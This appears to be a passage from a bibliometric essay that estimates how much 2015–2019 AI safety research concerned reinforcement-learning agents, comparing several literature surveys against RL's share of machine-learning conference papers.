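| Decision trees | 1,017 |
| Fuzzy systems | 929 |
| Optimization | 899 |
| Clustering algorithms | 763 |
| Genetic algorithms | 738 |
| Knowledge-based systems | 636 |

RL's absence from the list is only weak evidence that its share was small. If these are the 11 most frequent techniques, at most 636 articles had RL as a keyword. The collection must contain at least the 3,052 articles with the keyword "machine learning", so RL's keyword share would be at most 636 / 3,052, or 21%. The 14% keyword share of the FLI awards and the 14% of Larks's titles are both below that limit.

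The queries still make a low figure likely. One looks for "explainable" together with "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "AI", and another looks for "interpretable" or "interpretability" together with "artificial intelligence". Juric and colleagues ran every query except for privacy on all the fields of a record, not only on titles and abstracts. A paper that predicts loan defaults with a decision tree, and recommends the tree because a bank can interpret it, would probably match the interpretability query. Fuzzy systems, which reason with rules such as "if income is low, risk is high", are also promoted as interpretable.

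The journals support the same conclusion. The most frequent was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249 articles, followed by *IEEE Access*, *Neurocomputing*, *Information Sciences* and *Applied Soft Computing*. These journals publish much applied work on classification and forecasting, and few of the safety researchers in the earlier sections published in them.

The queries for topics close to RL agents were much narrower. To match, a paper on safe exploration had to contain both that phrase and "AI", an abbreviation many deep RL papers never use. A paper on value alignment also had to contain "artificial" and "ethics", which a technical paper on inferring rewards may have no reason to mention. Only four of the 13 queries (interruptibility, safe exploration, reward hacking and value alignment) concerned problems that researchers then discussed mostly in relation to agents. There was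 no query for "safe reinforcement learning".

Large queries dominate a pooled ranking. In an invented example, the interpretability query returns 2,000 papers, 1% of them about RL agents, and the safe-exploration query returns 50, 90% of them about RL agents. The combined share is (20 + 45) / 2,050, or about 3%, even though one of the two topics is almost entirely RL. Juric and colleagues found this kind of imbalance, with interpretability contributing most to the field's growth while safe exploration, distributional shift, interruptibility and reward hacking were only starting to emerge. They thought some organisations' decisions not to publish might have hidden work on these topics, as MIRI's decision did in Larks's reviews.

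Their own priorities were quite different from their ranking, which was based on a count of what indexed journals contained in 2019. They called value alignment the most important subfield in the long term, and wrote that work on RL and on learning rewards from people's actions and preferences would be very important for it.

### Safe RL in 383 papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh relied more on reading. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh explained that they wanted to see how well the empirical work matched the idea that AI safety means preventing extinction. That purpose favours a broad search. They searched two indexes for papers that combined an AI or machine-learning term, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. The search returned 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential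 papers added another 117. They screened all of these and kept 383, about one in seven.

To be included, a paper had to focus on AI, state a clear need for safe AI algorithms, and offer something beyond one narrow application. The 11 starting papers include the original paper on inverse RL, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and the debate proposal, all three of which count as broad. Starting from these papers might have favoured RL, but the citation search supplied at most 117 of the 383 papers, or 31%, assuming all 117 passed the screening.

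Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which terms appear together in titles and abstracts, and found four clusters: safe RL, human and social concerns, supervised learning, and adversarial attacks. Because these are clusters of terms, they don't show what share of the papers is about safe RL. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also inferred that a "significant portion" of the papers were about safe RL from prominent words such as "robust", "control", "agent" and "explore", but "robust" fits a paper on noisy image labels just as well.

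Much of the safe RL work uses constrained MDPs, which give each step a cost as well as a reward. The agent maximises its reward while keeping its expected total cost under a limit. If breaking the vase on the six-square floor has a cost of 1, the straight route has a reward of 8 and a cost of 1, and the detour has a reward of 6 and a cost of 0. With a limit of 0, the robot has to take the detour. With a limit of 0.5, it does best by taking each route half the time, for an average reward of 7.

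Constrained MDPs differ from the safety problem in *Concrete Problems* because the designer has already specified what the agent must avoid. A paper on constrained MDPs counts as strict under the codebook if its agent learns from reward, but it might not meet Riedel and Deibel's test of motive. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh observed that earlier work on training agents safely was mainly about technical and computational problems of RL, and that recent work had turned to matching an agent's rewards to human goals, so their RL papers from 2015 to 2019 are probably mostly of the conventional kind.

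They put this work in a separate category, "agent simulations", which covers constrained MDPs, inverse RL, reward learning and multi-agent RL. This category is close to the broad count, though it leaves out theoretical work on ideal agents. Applied algorithms are their largest method category and analysis frameworks their third largest, so agent simulations seem to be second. Theoretical algorithms make up about 10% of the papers.

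If each paper has only one category, these rankings put the share of agent simulations between about 10% and 40%. Agent simulations are at least as large a category as analysis frameworks, which make up at least 10%, the share of theoretical algorithms. Applied algorithms and agent simulations together make up at most 80%, and agent simulations make up at most half of that.

Unsafe exploration, which is mostly an RL topic, ranks fifth of eight risk types by number of papers. Four other types are at least as large, so it can't exceed a fifth of the total, again assuming one type per paper. But this limit leaves out RL papers on other risks, such as wrongly specified rewards.

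Both ranges cover papers up to 1 November 2023. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reported growth from 2016 but gave no yearly figures for RL, so later papers may well make up most of the total.

### What a cluster of alignment texts measures

In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues used an unsupervised clustering program to group similar texts. People then examine the groups and name them. This avoids the problem with Juric and colleagues' queries, which miss any topic that has no query. However, the program groups texts by their wording, regardless of what they study.

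The "agent alignment" cluster has 567 of 3,201 items, or 18%. The denominator is uncertain because the clusters hold more items than the 2,845 articles from arXiv and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. Dividing by 2,845 would give 20%.

The figure may be close to the strict share only by coincidence. If 80% of the items in the cluster and 5% of the items elsewhere were about RL agents, the strict total would be 454 + 132 = 586, which is also 18%. If the proportions were 50% and 5%, the strict share would be 13%. Someone would have to read a sample from every cluster to know which estimate is closer.

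The end date of March 2022 is a more serious problem, because most of the growth in alignment writing came late. *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI* explains that the researchers traced an apparent fall in arXiv papers in recent years to an error and corrected the published data. Any calculation of a share for 2015–2019 should therefore use the corrected data.

The interests of six researchers could also move the RL share by several points, even if they wrote some of their articles together. Each had more than 60 articles, which makes at least 366 author credits, more than a tenth of the number of items in the clusters.

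### RL's share of machine learning

RL's share of AI safety research means little without knowing its share of machine learning as a whole. If a quarter of all machine-learning papers had been about RL, a 24% share of safety papers would not show that safety researchers were especially interested in it.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 conference papers from 2017 to 2025. The papers came from the three machine-learning conferences missing from AI Topics, plus ACL (language research) and CVPR (computer vision). A program extracted key phrases from titles and any author-supplied keywords, then merged variants of the same term.

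They found about 138 RL papers among 2,445 in 2017 (5.6%) and about 1,202 among 19,800 in 2025 (6.1%), counting deep, offline and multi-agent RL. The share barely changed because the number of RL papers grew about as fast as the conferences did. But the share means something different in 2025, when many RL papers were probably about training language models.

For 2018 and 2019, Khanbayov and Kurban give the total number of papers (3,614 and 5,438) but show RL only in a graph. If RL had grown from 2017 at its average rate for the whole period, about 31% a year, there would have been about 237 RL papers in 2019, or 4.4% of the total. If it had grown as fast as the conferences, its share would have stayed at the 2017 level of 5.6%. Deep RL was fashionable in those years and may have grown faster than its later average, so the true share could be higher than both estimates. Nobody seems to have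 published a comparable figure for 2015 or 2016.

Including ACL and CVPR lowers the general share, because RL was uncommon in language and vision research. The three machine-learning conferences had 1,308 papers in 2017. On this count, RL made up at most 10.6% of them, which would require all 138 RL papers to have appeared there.

The five-conference share of 5.6% is the better baseline for judging whether safety researchers used RL more than AI researchers in general did. The 10.6% ceiling suits the narrower question of whether their use of RL differed from that of the machine-learning researchers they worked beside.

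Using heavily cited papers as the baseline would give RL a higher share of machine learning. Eger, Li and colleagues (2019) ranked papers in arXiv's machine-learning section by citations, adjusted for fair comparison, and sorted the top ones by task and method. The dominant topics centered on RL and "adversarial principles". RL agents and adversarial examples were also two of the biggest subjects in technical safety work. The match isn't exact, because adversarial methods include networks that learn by competing with each other as well as attacks on classifiers. But it suggests that safety researchers took up the most prominent machine learning of their day, which a comparison with the average paper would partly hide.

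Growth also makes five-year totals hard to compare. According to the AI Index (2021), the number of papers in arXiv's machine-learning section rose tenfold between 2015 and 2020. At a steady rate that is about 58% a year, so 2019 would hold 41% of all the papers from 2015 to 2019, and 2015 only 6%. By contrast, 22% of Larks's 63 technical items are in the 2019 review. Comparing the two totals therefore mostly means comparing different years, and it is better to compare single years or weight every year equally.

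### The ratio

Dividing RL's share of safety work by its share of machine learning gives a ratio that equals 1 if safety researchers studied RL as often as machine learning researchers in general. The calculations below are original. They use only technical items from the FLI awards and Larks's reviews, because nearly all conference papers are technical. Both figures for RL's share of machine learning come from the 2017 conferences.

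| Safety corpus | Rule | RL share | Divided by 5.6% | Divided by 10.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's technical awards, 2015 | Keyword | 5 of 24 (21%) | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| FLI's technical awards, 2015 | Strict | 1 of 24 (4%) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Larks's reviews, 2017–2019 | Keyword in title | 9 of 50 (18%) | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Larks's reviews, 2017–2019 | Strict | 12 of 50 (24%) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Alignment texts to March 2022 | Cluster | 567 of 3,201 (18%) | 3.1 | 1.7 |

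Larks's title keywords give the fairest comparison, since the years match and both counts depend on the authors' choice of words. The conference count is slightly more inclusive because it could also use the authors' keywords, so the ratio of 3.2 may be a little low. The strict ratios compare a reader's classifications with a program's, which seems tolerable for 2017–2019, when RL papers were nearly always about agents. The FLI ratios are the weakest because they compare 2015 proposals with 2017 papers.

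Chance could explain some of the excess. If safety researchers had used "reinforcement learning" in titles as often as it appeared in titles at the five conferences, about three of Larks's 50 items would have had such titles, and nine or more would have had them only about 0.2% of the time. At the higher baseline of 10.6%, the expected number is about five, and nine or more would occur about 8% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the strict excess, because 12 or more would occur only about 0.5% of the time even at the higher baseline. These calculations treat the items as independent, but several come from the same small teams.

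Although a strict share of 24% means that about three quarters of the papers were about something else, safety researchers in Larks's reviews were about two to four times as likely to study RL agents as other researchers were to write about RL. Krakovna's explanation, that RL was then the most promising framework for building artificial agents, would account for a ratio above 1, since researchers concerned about systems that act have more reason to study RL than those who mostly work on image classification and translation.

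The ratio depends on what counts as safety research as much as the share does. Counting ordinary adversarial-example papers as safety lowered the 2018 strict share from 23% to about 9% on the estimate from Toner and Acharya's clusters. The ratio then falls to 1.6 against the five conferences and 0.9 against the upper limit for the three machine-learning conferences. Part of this fall is arithmetic, because the more ordinary machine learning one counts as safety research, the more the safety corpus resembles machine learning as a whole, and the closer the ratio gets to 1.

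An average ratio also hides large differences between groups. On the strict count, MIRI's 5% over 2016–2019 is about 0.9 times the five-conference baseline of 5.6%, CHAI's 13% is 2.2 times, and DeepMind's 50% is about nine times. But DeepMind was one of the leading RL laboratories, so a fairer baseline for its safety papers would be RL's share of its other papers, which was surely far above 5.6%. With that baseline, DeepMind's ratio could be close to 1.

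The broad share has no proper baseline, because nobody has counted planners, game players and reward-inferring robots across machine learning. The closest substitute is AI Topics, where agents and four other artefacts accounted for about 90% of the mentions, or 18% each on average. If agents had at least that average, which is plausible given their prominence since the late 1990s, the broad share of 80% in Larks's reviews for 2017–2019 is at most about 4.4 times the agents' general share. The comparison is inexact because the 80% counts papers that a reader judged to be about decision-makers, while the AI Topics figure counts mentions of terms.
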